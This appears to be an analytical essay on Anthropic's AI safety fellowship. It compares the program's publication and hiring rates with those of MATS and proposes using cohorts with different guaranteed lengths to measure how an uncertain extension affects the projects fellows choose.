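According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those from past cohorts have joined the company full-time. The publication rate is near the 75% that MATS reported for its 2024 extension, but Anthropic's fellows receive about $15,000 a month for computing and work on projects proposed by the company's researchers. Because the two programs differ in so many ways, comparing their publication rates can't show how much the extra time matters.

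Anthropic's earlier figures were higher. In an announcement reposted on a jobs site, Anthropic said over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company. In its own advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic gave the 80% figure for its "previous cohorts". If the 80% figure refers only to the first cohort, it may describe about a dozen people.

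Anthropic shortened the program from six months to four, but other differences could each explain why fellows published at a lower rate. The newest fellows have had little time to publish. The two figures also may not measure the same thing, because a fellow can produce a paper before publishing it. Anthropic also expanded the program from a planned 10 to 15 people to more than 200, who may have had less attention from mentors or less experience than the first few.

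### Comparing programs by length

Publication rates would be a poor way to compare even programs that differed only in length, because extra time helps people publish on large and small problems alike. Comparing the questions that fellows choose at the start would be a better test.

Anthropic's program is unusually well suited to separating the effect of an uncertain extension from the effect of total time. The first cohort was due to have a full six months. For the cohort starting in October 2025, Anthropic advertised about two months, with a possible four more depending on how well the collaboration was going. Fellows in both cohorts could end up with six months, but those in the later cohort couldn't count on it when they chose their projects. Any difference between the two cohorts' first project descriptions would be evidence about the effect of that uncertainty.

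If the October fellows started with quicker projects or used toy systems as proxies more often, the uncertainty would be a likely cause. If they chose similar projects, they may have expected to get the extension, or the mentors who pitched the projects may have influenced their choices more than the timetable did. The comparison would have weaknesses, because AI systems improved between March and October and the first cohort was small enough that only a large difference would be noticeable. MATS could make a more reliable comparison by adapting the earlier random-assignment experiment to its six- and twelve-month extensions.
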